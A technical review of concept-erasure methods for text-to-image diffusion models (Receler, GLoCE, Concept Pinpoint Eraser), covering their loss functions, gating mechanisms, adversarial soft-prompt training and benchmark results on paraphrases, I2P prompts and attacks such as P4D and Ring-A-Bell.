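Violence is harder still to locate, because it often depends on how things relate, as when a knife is at someone's throat rather than on a chopping board. The map for "violence" might highlight a weapon, a face, blood or nothing in particular. On the I2P benchmark, Receler still reduced the share of violent images from 46.3% to 27.1%, compared with 35.1% for ESD and 34.1% for UCE. On hate, another concept without a clear location, it did worse than ESD, at 28.6% against 26.8%. These figures are for the complete method. In the ablation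 that isolates the mask, accuracy on other classes rose from 77.4% to 79.8%, but the test covered only the ten object classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs, so it gives no evidence about styles or violence.

Receler computes no mask once training ends, and every module adds its output at every location for every prompt. If a prompt paraphrases "car" without using the word, the lack of a map for "car" therefore makes no difference during generation. Whether the eraser detects the stealth bomber in a paraphrase for "airplane" depends on the features that reach it and on what it learned to do with them.

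This protection is limited because the frozen model and the erased model that generates the latents are always prompted with the plain concept name during training. If the concept is "car", the penalty discourages eraser output on the usual surroundings, such as roads and car parks. The eraser isn't trained directly on a horse standing beside a car, or on a horse alone, so Huang and colleagues rely on the restraint carrying over to such scenes.

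### How much Receler preserves

Huang and colleagues tested this alongside the paraphrases by prompting each erased model for the nine CIFAR-10 classes that should remain. They generated one image from each of the 50 descriptions per class, or 450 images per erased model, and used the object detector Grounding DINO to check whether each image contained the object in its prompt. The table gives the average accuracy on the nine remaining classes, in percent.

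| Erased class | Untouched model | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 88.8 | 83.6 | 84.9 | 88.4 |
| Automobile | 87.2 | 79.8 | 79.1 | 81.3 |
| Bird | 87.0 | 72.9 | 81.8 | 82.2 |
| Cat | 87.9 | 71.8 | 82.0 | 80.4 |
| Deer | 86.7 | 68.0 | 78.0 | 76.7 |
| Dog | 87.4 | 70.0 | 82.2 | 74.7 |
| Frog | 87.8 | 79.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 |
| Horse | 87.3 | 68.2 | 75.8 | 80.4 |
| Ship | 90.4 | 86.7 | 87.3 | 88.2 |
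| Truck | 88.3 | 79.1 | 81.6 | 84.7 |
| Average | 87.9 | 75.9 | 81.6 | 82.1 |

Receler clearly preserves more than ESD. Its lead over UCE is half a percentage point, or about 22 images out of 4,500, which is too small to rank the two on preservation. The stronger case for Receler is that it preserves about as much as UCE while erasing far more reliably when prompts paraphrase the concept. Forget-Me-Not preserved more than either, at 87.4%, but the erased class still appeared in 83.1% of images.

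Receler lost an average of 9.3 points on the remaining classes after erasing one of the four mammals (cat, deer, dog or horse), and 3.5 after erasing one of the other six classes. ESD's losses followed the same pattern but were about twice as large. Three of the nine classes that remain after erasing a mammal are also mammals, so much of the damage probably falls on similar animals, although the table doesn't break the figures down that far. The mask offers little protection against this because it exempts the region where the erased concept appears. When Receler erases dogs, the eraser is free to respond strongly in that region to fur and four legs, which horses also have.

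To test the quality of everyday pictures, Huang and colleagues generated images from 30,000 COCO captions with the "nudity" eraser attached. Receler reached an FID of 14.10 and a CLIP score of 31.02, both better than ESD's 15.31 and 30.24. Its FID was also slightly below the original model's 14.27, but the difference is too small to show that erasure improved the pictures.

Neither test directly measures whether the mask confines the erasure to the target concept. A horse detector will still detect the horse if the eraser has repainted the field behind it, and FID compares large collections of images, not individual images before and after erasure. In the CIFAR-10 test, the prompts for the remaining classes also describe scenes centered on objects other than the erased one. A direct test would use images that contain both the target concept and something that should be preserved.

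### GLoCE: a gate that works during generation

Lee, Lim and Chun ran such a test in *Localized Concept Erasure for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (CVPR 2025). They point out that earlier work had mostly measured preservation with prompts that omit the target concept. Their method, GLoCE, also attaches a small module to the outputs of the network's layers, but this module switches on or off separately at each image location during generation.

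"Training-free" means that the method uses no gradient steps. To erase a celebrity, the program generates three images for each of several concepts and records the feature vectors inside the network. The concepts are the target, a general stand-in ("a celebrity"), a few similar celebrities the model should still be able to generate, and a few dissimilar ones, called mapping concepts, that supply replacement features. Principal component analysis then finds the few directions along which each concept's vectors mainly vary.

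Let $\mu_{\text{tar}}$ and $\mu_{\text{map}}$ be the average vectors for the target and the mapping concepts, and let the columns of $V_{\text{tar}}$ and $V_{\text{map}}$ be their main directions. With its terms rearranged, the replacement for a vector $X$ is

$$X_{\text{new}} = \eta\,\Big[\mu_{\text{map}} + V_{\text{map}}V_{\text{map}}^T\,\big(I - V_{\text{tar}}V_{\text{tar}}^T\big)\,(X - \mu_{\text{tar}})\Big]$$

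Read from right to left, the formula subtracts the target's average from the vector, removes the part along the target's main directions (16 for celebrities), keeps only what lies along the two main directions of the mapping concepts, and adds the mapping concepts' average. The factor $\eta$ sets the strength. Lee and colleagues derive this formula as the exact solution of a least-squares problem, so they need no training.

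Applied everywhere, the replacement would also change the faces of people who should stay. A gate $s(X)$ between 0 and 1 therefore mixes the old vector with the new one:

$$f(X) = (1 - s(X))\,X + s(X)\,X_{\text{new}}, \qquad s(X) = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(\|V^T(X-\beta)\|^2 - \gamma)\big)$$

Here $\beta$ is the average vector for "a celebrity", and $V$ contains the single direction in which the target differs most from that average. The squared length measures how far $X$ lies in that direction, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ converts the difference between the squared length and the cut-off $\gamma$ into a number between 0 and 1. The program sets $\gamma$ above the average peak value for the similar celebrities, by a margin that grows with the variance of those peaks. It also makes $\alpha$ very large, so in practice the gate acts as a switch. With the celebrity settings, it goes from 1%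 to 99% open as the squared length rises by 0.005.

Receler uses attention maps for the concept's name, and only during training. GLoCE's gate uses the image features themselves, so it can open for a face that the prompt never names if its features are close enough to those in the sample images. Maps in the supplement by Lee and colleagues show the gate opening over the target's region in several layers and at several generation steps.

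Each module has about 100,000 parameters, a thirtieth as many as Receler's eraser, and takes two minutes to prepare on an A6000 GPU. When many concepts are erased, only the module whose gate is most open acts at each location.

### What the gate preserves

For the main test, Lee and colleagues erased 50 celebrities at once and used 600 prompts, each naming one erased celebrity and one person the model should still draw. They kept only prompts for which a celebrity detector identified both people in the original model's images with at least 99% confidence.

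| Method | Erased celebrity recognised (%) | Other celebrity recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | 17.17 | 13.17 |
| ESD-u | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| UCE | 0.00 | 20.67 |
| MACE | 9.50 | 81.83 |
| GLoCE without its gate | 0.67 | 74.83 |
| GLoCE | 1.17 | 95.17 |

Without the gate, the erasure is slightly more thorough, but the other person becomes unrecognisable in a quarter of the pictures. MACE, which fine-tunes small adapters, also uses masks of the target region while preparing the edit, but gets them from a separate segmentation network. It came second at preserving the other celebrity, which fits the idea that localisation helps, but it differs from the remaining methods in too many ways to credit the masks alone. Lee and colleagues did not test Receler.

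GLoCE's lead is smaller for ordinary objects. In the supplement, Lee and colleagues erased "dog" and prompted for a dog together with another object. The other object survived in 92.37% of images with GLoCE and 90.68% with ESD, while a dog remained in 5.08% of images with GLoCE and 14.41% with ESD. When they erased "airplane", the other object survived in 94.92% of images with GLoCE and 84.75% with ESD. GLoCE's lead may be larger for celebrities because all faces share most of their features, so an ungated edit to one face easily spoils another.

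For nudity, Lee and colleagues raised the strength $\eta$ from 1 to 5. NudeNet then found 8 exposed body parts in images from the I2P prompts, down from 743 with the original model, and the FID on COCO captions was 13.39. They acknowledge in the supplement that images follow their prompts less closely at this strength. At strength 1 the count was 77, still below the next-best method's 89. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against the strength-5 version for 39.44% of prompts, so the gate or the replacement can still miss features that an optimiser finds.

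The gate has a cut-off to tune, like the threshold in Receler's mask. When Lee and colleagues lowered the margin above the similar celebrities from 2.5 to 0.5, recognition of the other person fell from 95.17% to 80.17%. Raising it to 5 improved that figure to 97.83% but left 6.50% of the erased celebrities recognisable. The choice of replacement, or mapping concept, also matters. When it was "a person", 9.67% of the erased celebrities stayed recognisable, presumably because the average features of a person overlap too much with those of any particular one.

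GLoCE handles styles more easily than a mask over an object would, because its gate can open across the whole image. Lee and colleagues erased 100 artists' styles and show portraits in which the style disappears and the sitter remains, though they judge this test by eye. GLoCE also works on Stable Diffusion 3, where joint attention interferes with Receler's mask, because its gate needs no attention maps. With "Barack Obama" erased on that model, the other celebrity remained recognisable in 75.90% of images, far more than ESD's 2.47% but well below GLoCE's figures on the older model.

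*Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure* argues in its introduction that GLoCE, though designed to preserve other concepts, degrades them while suppressing the target, and that such localized methods don't account for concepts closely related to the target. GLoCE's design makes this plausible. Its gate tests a vector along one direction, and the program sets the cut-off from about three similar concepts. A fourth concept that resembles the target more closely than those three can also open the gate.

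## Training the eraser against learned prompts in Receler

The ESD loss and the mask penalty use only one prompt, the concept's plain name. An eraser that removes cars when the prompt is "car" can satisfy both and still let the model draw a jeep. Receler therefore adds an attack to the training. It searches for a soft prompt that makes the erased model draw the concept again, trains the eraser to withstand that prompt, and repeats the two steps. This is the usual alternating approach to the min-max problem.

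### The attack step

Receler begins each training round by freezing the eraser and appending 16 adjustable vectors, $e_{\text{Adv}}$, to the embedding $e_c$ of the concept's name. This gives the prompt $e' = [e_c; e_{\text{Adv}}]$. Each vector in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 768 numbers, so the attack can adjust 12,288 numbers in total. In every cross-attention layer, each added vector supplies one more key and one more value, and image locations can attend to it as they would to a word.

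Gradient descent then adjusts the vectors to reduce

$$L_{\text{Adv}} = \mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(x_t, e', t) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, e_c, t)\|^2$$

Here $\theta$ is the frozen network and $\theta'$ is the same network with the eraser attached. The latent $x_t$ comes from the erased model, prompted with the concept's name. If the loss fell to zero, the erased model given the soft prompt would predict the same noise that the original model predicts for "car". As in the ESD loss, the frozen model supplies the target, so the attack needs neither pictures of cars nor a car classifier.

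Huang and colleagues intend the soft prompts to imitate paraphrases as well as deliberate attacks. However, the word "car" stays in the prompt throughout, while a real paraphrase may avoid it. The eraser's modules receive only the features that leave cross-attention, so any resemblance between soft prompts and paraphrases has to arise there. Training on soft prompts will help the eraser handle "jeep" if both lead to a car through similar features. The loss doesn't guarantee that similarity, so whether the training helps has to be tested by experiment.

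### The erasure step

Next, the program fixes the soft prompt and trains the eraser. Huang and colleagues write their erasing loss with the plain embedding $e_c$, but they describe this step as erasing the images that the learned prompts produce. That implies a loss with $e'$ as the erased model's input:

$$\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(x_t, e', t) - \epsilon_{\text{target}}\|^2$$

The target is the same as in the ESD loss because the frozen model still computes it from the concept's plain name. Receler adds the mask penalty, updates the eraser, and starts the next round by attacking the updated eraser.

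Both steps push on the same prediction, but towards different targets. Subtracting the eraser's target from the attack's gives

$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t, e_c, t) - \epsilon_{\text{target}} = (1+\eta)\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t, e_c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\big)$$

At strength $\eta = 1$, the targets are twice as far apart as the original model's predictions with and without the concept.

In the earlier worked example, the frozen model predicted 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 for "car", which put the eraser's target at −0.1. If the eraser hits that target for "car", the attack's loss starts at $(-0.1 - 0.5)^2 = 0.36$ with a soft prompt that changes nothing. If the attack raises the prediction to 0.4, its loss falls to 0.01, and guidance at scale 7.5 gives $0.2 + 7.5 \times 0.2 = 1.70$. The original model's value was 2.45, so most of the push towards cars has returned. The erasure step then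 pulls the prediction for this soft prompt back down towards −0.1. Training works to the extent that each new attack raises the prediction less than the last. If the next one reaches only 0.25, the guided value is 0.575, and the push towards cars is a sixth of what it was in the original model.

The supplement gives these settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Vectors in the soft prompt | 16 |
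| Attack steps | 50 |
| Learning rate for the soft prompt | 0.1, with a weight decay of 0.1 |
| Learning rate for the eraser | 0.0003 |
| Strength of negative guidance, $\eta$ | 1 |
| Mask threshold, $\tau$ | 0.1 |
| Weight of the mask penalty | 0.1 for CIFAR-10 classes, 1.0 for the I2P concepts, 0.01 for nudity |

Receler takes the attack's learning rate and weight decay from P4D, an attack with a similar loss that also appears in the tests below. Weight decay pulls the vectors slightly towards zero at each step. The high learning rate lets the soft prompt move a long way in 50 steps, while the eraser changes slowly.

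The mask threshold is low. In the four-by-four example from the previous section, a threshold of 0.1 would exempt every cell except the four corners from the penalty. The penalty's weight varies by a factor of 100 between tasks. It is lowest for nudity, where it least restricts changes to the rest of the picture, and highest for the I2P list, whose concepts are the hardest to locate.

### Paraphrased prompts

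Huang and colleagues published their results in 2023 and 2024, all on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model. In the test on the ten CIFAR-10 classes, each erased model generated 150 images from the plain prompt and 150 from the 50 ChatGPT paraphrases, three per paraphrase. Grounding DINO, at its default threshold of 0.5, checked every image for the erased object.

Some of the paraphrases still contain the class name. The supplement reports how often for each class and notes that the concept is harder to identify when the name appears less often. The paraphrases are also much longer than the plain prompts, so vocabulary is not the only difference.

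The table shows how often the detector found the erased class, in percent. The last column is for plain prompts and the others are for paraphrases.

| Erased class | Untouched model | ESD | UCE | Receler | Receler, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 79.3 | 33.3 | 58.0 | 16.7 | 10.0 |
| Automobile | 94.0 | 81.3 | 79.3 | 62.0 | 46.7 |
| Bird | 96.0 | 54.0 | 63.3 | 26.7 | 3.3 |
| Cat | 88.0 | 18.0 | 16.0 | 0.7 | 11.3 |
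| Deer | 98.7 | 40.7 | 15.3 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Dog | 92.0 | 27.3 | 49.3 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Frog | 88.7 | 38.7 | 28.0 | 17.3 | 23.3 |
| Horse | 92.7 | 41.3 | 34.0 | 6.0 | 7.3 |
| Ship | 65.3 | 32.0 | 41.3 | 20.7 | 24.0 |
| Truck | 84.0 | 32.7 | 39.3 | 19.3 | 14.0 |
| Average | 87.9 | 39.9 | 42.4 | 17.6 | 14.9 |

Receler's advantage is almost entirely on paraphrased prompts. On plain prompts, the object still appears in an average of 14.9% of its images, 2.2 percentage points less than with ESD or UCE. With paraphrases, Receler's average rises to only 17.6%, while ESD's more than doubles and ends up 22.3 points higher than Receler's. For six of the ten classes, Receler removes the object more often with paraphrases than with the plain name. This would be expected if the eraser had learned to recognise the object and not just one word for it. Part of the effect may come from the paraphrases being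 longer, since the original model also draws the object less often from them.

Automobiles are the clear exception. They still appear in 62.0% of the images from paraphrases (93 of 150), and without them Receler's average would be 12.7%. They also appear in 46.7% of the images from the plain prompt, about as often as with ESD (44.0%) and UCE (46.0%). Since three such different methods share this weakness, the cause is probably the concept or the detector. Captions usually say "car", so the word "automobile" may be only weakly linked to what the model knows about cars, and the detector may count vans or pickups as automobiles. *M-ErasureBench* (2026) later tested Receler and again found automobile the worst of the ten classes, at 50.67% on ordinary text prompts.

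Birds show the opposite pattern. The plain name produces a bird in only 3.3% of images, but paraphrases produce one in 26.7%. "Bird" covers owls, flamingos and penguins, and the soft prompts that the attack found during training may have missed some of them.

Huang and colleagues combine erasure and preservation into one score, a harmonic mean of three percentages: images without the object for plain prompts, images without it for paraphrases, and images in which one of the other nine classes survives. For airplanes, these are 90.0, 83.3 and 88.4, which gives

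$$H = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{90.0} + \frac{1}{83.3} + \frac{1}{88.4}} = 87.1$$

The ordinary average is almost the same, 87.2, because the three values are close together. A harmonic mean falls faster when one value is low. For automobiles, the values are 53.3, 38.0 and 81.3, so the ordinary average is 57.5 and the harmonic mean is 52.3. Methods that preserve other classes but fail to erase the target therefore score low. Forget-Me-Not, which preserved the other classes best, has an $H$ of only 14.2.

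Over all ten classes, Receler scores 83.2, UCE 72.0 and ESD 71.6. Huang and colleagues compute these scores from the averaged percentages. Averaging the ten per-class scores instead gives 82.1 for Receler and 70.0 for UCE, so Receler leads UCE by either method.

### Prompts that people wrote

The I2P prompts are closer to ordinary misuse, since real users wrote them. On these prompts, Huang and colleagues tested the single eraser trained on the whole list of harmful concepts. They used NudeNet and Q16, a classifier for offensive images, to identify inappropriate images. Their comparison includes Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), which applies negative guidance during generation without changing the model's weights. The figures are percentages of inappropriate images.

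| Category | Untouched model | SLD | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 44.2 | 22.5 | 26.8 | 36.4 | 28.6 |
| Harassment | 37.5 | 22.1 | 24.0 | 29.5 | 21.7 |
| Violence | 46.3 | 31.8 | 35.1 | 34.1 | 27.1 |
| Self-harm | 47.9 | 30.0 | 33.7 | 30.8 | 24.8 |
| Sexual | 60.2 | 52.4 | 35.0 | 25.5 | 29.4 |
| Shocking | 59.5 | 40.5 | 40.1 | 41.1 | 34.8 |
| Illegal activity | 40.0 | 22.1 | 26.7 | 29.0 | 21.3 |
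| Overall | 48.9 | 33.7 | 32.8 | 31.3 | 27.0 |

Receler produces the smallest overall share of inappropriate images, but that share is still more than a quarter, and its lead is much smaller than with the paraphrased objects. SLD and ESD do better than Receler on hate, and UCE does better on sexual content. Receler and SLD are less than a percentage point apart on harassment and illegal activity, although SLD involves no training.

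The smaller margin makes sense because adversarial training protects a concept against unexpected wordings, which matters most when the plain name already identifies the images to be erased. Words like "hate" and "illegal activity" don't describe a particular look. The attack and the eraser both take their targets from the frozen model's predictions with and without the word, and for words this abstract, those predictions may have little to do with the images that a classifier flags.

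Nudity is easier to define, and Huang and colleagues trained a separate eraser for it. NudeNet detected 743 exposed body parts in the original model's images, 179 with UCE, 139 with ESD and 115 with Receler. One of the detector's eight categories fell from 266 to 13 with Receler, which accounts for 40% of its total reduction. Two other categories fell from 148 to 39 and from 170 to 26, but ESD left fewer in both.

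Adversarial training isn't necessary for a low count on these prompts. GLoCE, which uses no adversarial prompts, started from the same count and left fewer exposed body parts even at its ordinary strength. The shared starting count suggests that both groups used the same detector settings, though small differences in set-up could still matter.

### Prompts that an attacker optimises

P4D, a white-box attack, and Ring-A-Bell, a black-box attack, test more directly whether the adversarial training achieves its purpose. The table gives the attack success rate, which Huang and colleagues call the failure rate, in percent. "Ablating" trains the model to treat the target concept as a broader anchor concept, so that "cat", for example, gives the same prediction as "animal".

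| Method | CIFAR-10 average, P4D | Nudity, Ring-A-Bell | Nudity, P4D | Violence, Ring-A-Bell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget-Me-Not | 88.3 | 94.7 | 89.4 | 98.8 |
| Ablating | 85.4 | 96.8 | 82.8 | 100.0 |
| SLD | 60.5 | 86.3 | 56.3 | 80.4 |
| ESD | 48.1 | 55.8 | 54.3 | 86.0 |
| UCE | 53.8 | 49.5 | 51.9 | 76.8 |
| Receler | 13.7 | 1.1 | 31.2 | 59.2 |

For CIFAR-10 objects, P4D is no more effective against Receler than plain "A photo of" prompts. The object reappears in 13.7% of images with P4D's prompts and 14.9% with the plain ones. Against ESD, P4D raises the figure from 17.1% to 48.1%. Receler's training includes a search similar to P4D's, so it should do well here, and the result is stronger evidence about P4D and similar attacks than about attacks in general.

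The nudity results depend heavily on the attack. The percentages for Ring-A-Bell are all consistent with a set of 95 prompts, which would mean that one prompt succeeded. With P4D, which adapts to the model it attacks, nearly a third succeed. The higher figure is the better guide to the risk of releasing the weights.

Receler is weakest at erasing violence, which the Ring-A-Bell attack restores in 59.2% of images. Every other method does worse, but an eraser that fails more than half the time gives little protection against a determined attacker.

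Both attacks also have to find actual words, while the attack inside Receler's training can use any vectors. The tests therefore cover a smaller range of inputs than the training does, and they don't show how well the finished eraser resists an outside attacker who also feeds vectors straight to the U-Net.

### What the mask and the soft prompts contribute

Huang and colleagues run the full ablation on the CIFAR-10 paraphrases. For the first row, they fine-tune the whole network with the ESD loss, which gives almost the same results as ESD itself. For the other four rows, they train only the eraser.

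| What is trained | Mask penalty | Soft prompts | Erased class still found (%) | Other classes found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | No | No | 39.4 | 75.2 |
| Eraser | No | No | 34.9 | 77.4 |
| Eraser | Yes | No | 26.3 | 79.8 |
| Eraser | No | Yes | 20.9 | 76.2 |
| Eraser | Yes | Yes | 17.6 | 82.1 |

Soft prompts on their own improve robustness the most, reducing the erased-class rate from 34.9% to 20.9%. They also lower preservation by 1.2 points, which is plausible because the eraser has to respond to a wider range of features, some of which will occur in pictures of other things.

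The mask also improves robustness, which is more surprising because Huang and colleagues introduced it to protect the rest of the image. Without adversarial training, it lowers the figure for the erased class from 34.9% to 26.3%. One possible reason is that an eraser without the mask can reduce its loss by changing the road and sky, and so comes to depend on surroundings that usually go with the plain word "car". Paraphrases describe cars in other places. If the penalty forces the eraser to work on the car itself, what it learns should transfer better to those prompts. Huang and colleagues say only that the two components benefit each other, and they report no experiment testing this explanation.

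The robustness gains from the mask and the soft prompts overlap. The mask alone removes 8.6 points and the soft prompts alone remove 14.0, but together they remove 17.3, less than the sum of 22.6. The mask helps preservation more, however, when soft prompts are also used. It adds 5.9 points with them and 2.4 without, and the larger gain more than offsets the loss the soft prompts cause. This fits the idea that adversarial training makes the eraser more active everywhere, leaving more stray output for the penalty to suppress.

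That explanation doesn't explain why, with the mask in place, adding soft prompts raises preservation from 79.8% to 82.1%, when one would expect a small loss. The difference is about 100 of the 4,500 test images, more than chance in the images alone would usually produce. Variation between training runs could be larger, but the ablation doesn't measure it and gives only one figure per row.

The supplement has a second ablation, which varies the number of attack steps while keeping the mask:

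| Attack steps | Erased class still found (%) | Other classes found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24.9 | 81.5 |
| 50 | 17.6 | 82.1 |
| 100 | 23.3 | 81.7 |

Preservation is nearly the same in all three settings, and always higher than the 79.8% of the version without soft prompts. The unexpected gain therefore seems less likely to be the result of one lucky run, although all three comparisons use the same baseline.

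Robustness is much more sensitive to the number of attack steps. Using 50 steps lowers the 26.3% that the mask achieves without soft prompts by 8.7 points, while 10 steps lower it by only 1.4 and 100 steps by only 3.0. Too short a search presumably finds weak prompts that add little to the eraser's training. Why a longer search also does worse is less clear. After 100 steps, the soft prompt may be so specialised that training against it no longer helps with ordinary descriptions, or 50 steps may have done best partly by chance.

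Huang and colleagues chose 50 steps by comparing results on the same CIFAR-10 paraphrases they use for the main comparison, so the 17.6% figure is probably somewhat better than Receler would achieve on new paraphrases. This choice cannot explain Receler's lead over the older methods, because even with the worst of the three settings, the erased object appears 15 percentage points less often than with ESD.

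## Gated erasers: the Concept Pinpoint Eraser

Receler's modules have no gate, so training alone has to keep their output small when a prompt is unrelated to the target concept. *Concept Pinpoint Eraser for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Residual Attention Gate* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) puts a gate inside each module. The gate in the Concept Pinpoint Eraser (CPE) responds to the text embedding, while the gate in GLoCE, which three of the same researchers also developed, responds to image features.

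CPE leaves the U-Net frozen, as Receler does, but attaches its modules to the key and value projections of cross-attention. Huang and colleagues consider edits there vulnerable to paraphrases. Lee and colleagues object to earlier edits of these projections because the edits are linear.

### Why a linear edit disturbs other concepts

A projection multiplies the text embedding $E$ by a matrix $W$. If fine-tuning changes the matrix by $\Delta W$, the output becomes

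$$(W + \Delta W)E = WE + \Delta W E$$

This is the same as keeping the old matrix and adding a linear module $\Delta W$ beside it. To erase a concept while preserving everything else, $\Delta W E$ has to be large for that concept's embedding and close to zero for every other embedding.

Two dimensions are enough to see the conflict. Let "car" be the vector (1, 0), "truck" (0.8, 0.6) and "horse" (0, 1), and let the projection output a single number. An edit that lowers the output for "car" by 1 must have the form $\Delta W = (-1, b)$, where $b$ is free:

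| $b$ | Change for "car" | Change for "truck" | Change for "horse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −0.80 | 0 |
| 0.35 | −1 | −0.59 | 0.35 |
| 1.33 | −1 | 0 | 1.33 |

No value of $b$ leaves both "truck" and "horse" alone.

The general argument has two steps. Lee and colleagues first prove that the change in a cross-attention layer's output is at most a weighted sum of the sizes of $\Delta W_k E$ and $\Delta W_v E$, the changes to the keys and values. This assumes only that the embeddings and image features have bounded size. They then assume that the token vectors of the concepts to be preserved form Gaussian clusters. Cluster $r$ has weight $\pi_r$, centre $\mu_r$ and the same variance $\sigma_r^2$ in every direction. For one token $e$, the expected squared change is then

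$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\Delta W e\|^2 = \Big(\sum_r \pi_r \sigma_r^2\Big)\|\Delta W\|^2 + \sum_r \pi_r \|\Delta W \mu_r\|^2$$

where $\|\Delta W\|^2$ is the sum of the matrix's squared entries. The second term disappears if the edit has no effect on any of the cluster centres. The first is positive for every edit, and it grows as the edit gets stronger.

This argument concerns an upper bound, and a large upper bound doesn't mean that the picture changes much. The first term may also be tiny. The smallest edit that shifts a vector $e$ by $\delta$ has a squared size of $\|\delta\|^2/\|e\|^2$. If the squared length of $e$ is around $768\sigma^2$, as it would be if most of its length came from the spread within a cluster, the first term is 1/768 of the squared change to the target. In the small example, with $b = 0$, equal weights for "truck" and "horse" and a standard deviation of 0.1, the first term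 is 0.01 and the second is 0.32, so the damage comes mostly from the overlap between "truck" and "car".

A linear edit can avoid such overlaps if someone lists the concepts to protect. *SPEED* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) restricts the edit to the null space of the listed concepts, meaning the directions in which their vectors have no component, so the edit leaves those vectors unchanged. If "horse" is the only concept on the list, this gives $b = 0$. Each independent vector on the list uses up one dimension, and adding "truck" leaves no direction for the edit. Real embeddings have 768 dimensions, which allows a much longer but still limited list. *SPEED* therefore keeps only the concepts that the erasure would affect most. Li and colleagues report erasing 100 concepts in five seconds. The argument for a nonlinear module is thus strongest for concepts that nobody thought to list.

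### Inside the residual attention gate

Each CPE module adds a correction $R(E)$ to the original output $WE$:

$$R(E) = U_4^T U_3\, E\, f(E), \qquad f(E) = A\,S(v^T E A), \qquad A = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(U_1E)^T(U_2E)}{\sqrt{m}}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the number of tokens. The matrices $U_1$ and $U_2$ compress each token's vector to 16 numbers. Comparing the compressed tokens gives the attention weights $A$, and the product $EA$ replaces each token's vector with a weighted average over the whole prompt. The vector $v$ turns each average into a score, which the sigmoid $S$ converts into a gate value. Finally, $U_3$ and $U_4$ compute the correction from the averaged vectors, scaled by their gate values.

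The averaging matters because a concept often takes several words. Lee and colleagues give the example of erasing Bill Clinton while keeping Bill Murray. A gate that scored each token separately would gain little from "Bill", but this one can combine it with the surname. A score of 6 opens the gate to 0.998, and a score of −6 closes it to 0.002. The formula doesn't guarantee a negative score for unrelated prompts, so training has to produce it.

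All cross-attention layers share $U_1$, $U_2$ and $v$, since whether a prompt contains the concept doesn't depend on the layer. Only $U_3$ and $U_4$ differ between projections, and for celebrities and styles they have rank 1, so each correction points along one fixed direction. The eraser therefore has about 75,000 parameters per concept, less than 0.01% of Stable Diffusion's total and about a fortieth as many as Receler's eraser. For explicit content, Lee and colleagues raise the ranks to 64 and 4, which increases the count to 295,000 parameters per concept.

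The correction depends on neither the image nor the timestep, so a program could compute it once per prompt. When several concepts are erased, only the module with the highest gate value acts on each token, at full strength. This avoids the dilution from averaging Receler's erasers. But as with Receler's eraser, anyone with the model's weights can remove the module. Li and colleagues call erasure by external modules fragile in open-source settings.

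### The anchoring loss and its anchor concepts

The erasing loss works directly on keys and values:

$$L_{\text{era}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|WE_{\text{tar}} + R(E_{\text{tar}}) - \big[WE_{\text{sur}} - \eta W(E_{\text{tar}} - E_{\text{sur}})\big]\big\|^2$$

$E_{\text{tar}}$ is the embedding of the target, and $E_{\text{sur}}$ is the embedding of a harmless replacement. The replacement is "a person" for celebrities, "real photograph" for styles and "a person in modest clothing" for explicit content. With $\eta = 0$, the module would give the celebrity's name the same keys and values as "a person". A positive $\eta$ moves them further from the celebrity's original keys and values, as in negative guidance. If some output is 0.5 for the celebrity and 0.2 for "a person", then $\eta = 0.3$ sets the training target at $0.2 - 0.3 \times (0.5 - 0.2) = 0.11$.

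The attention anchoring loss penalises any correction for the anchor concepts, which here are concepts the model should keep:

$$L_{\text{att}} = \mathbb{E}\,\|R(E_{\text{anc}})\|$$

Lee and colleagues weight this penalty with the constants from their upper bound, which they compute from the model's parameters. The penalty weights changes to keys much more heavily than changes to values, and its weights are largest near the middle of the U-Net.

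For a celebrity, the Concept Pinpoint Eraser's anchors are the 50 names with the most similar text embeddings, chosen from ChatGPT's list of 500 famous people, and 100 expressions that mean roughly "celebrities". For an artist's style, the 50 names come from a list of 1,734 artists, and the 100 expressions mean roughly "famous artists". For explicit content, the method uses 240 sentences from ChatGPT.

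To cover the space between anchors, the program adds slight noise to two anchor embeddings and mixes them in random proportions. More noise weakened the erasure. A detector recognised 0.37% of the erased celebrities at a noise scale of 0.001, 23.56% at 0.01 and 50.39% at 0.1, presumably because the noisy anchors had begun to cover the targets themselves. With only everyday COCO captions as anchors, the detector recognised 81.56% of the celebrities who should remain, compared with 88.26% with the full selection of anchors.

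### Training against adversarial embeddings

A selective gate is easier to evade, because it may open only for the few phrasings it has seen in training. CPE therefore alternates between training the module and attacking it. The attack freezes the module and learns $N$ embeddings $E_{\text{adv}}^n$, each of which it adds to the target's embedding to give $E'_n = E_{\text{tar}} + E_{\text{adv}}^n$. Its loss is

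$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}\,\|WE'_n + R(E'_n) - WE_{\text{tar}}\|$$

If this loss fell to zero, the altered embeddings would produce the keys and values that the original model computes for the target. A small change that closes the gate is one way to reduce the loss. The next stage trains the module on the plain target and all $N$ altered versions, and keeps the anchoring loss.

For a celebrity, the first stage trains the module for 1,800 steps without an attack. Each of the four later stages has 450 attack steps followed by 450 erasing steps. Styles take 10 stages and explicit content takes 20. The program keeps adjusting the same set of embeddings from stage to stage, so it doesn't store earlier attacks.

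| | Receler | CPE |
|---|---|---|
| Target of the attack's loss | The original noise prediction for the concept | The original keys and values for the concept |
| What the attack learns | 16 vectors appended to the concept's embedding | Full-length embeddings added to the concept's embedding |
| Number trained at once | One soft prompt | 16 embeddings, or 64 for explicit content |
| Attack steps per round | 50 | 450, or 1,200 for explicit content |

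CPE can run more steps because neither its attack nor its erasure runs the whole U-Net. Erasing one celebrity takes two minutes on an A6000 GPU without the attacks and seven with them. Erasing all 50 celebrities takes about six hours, compared with four hours for ESD and about six minutes for UCE.

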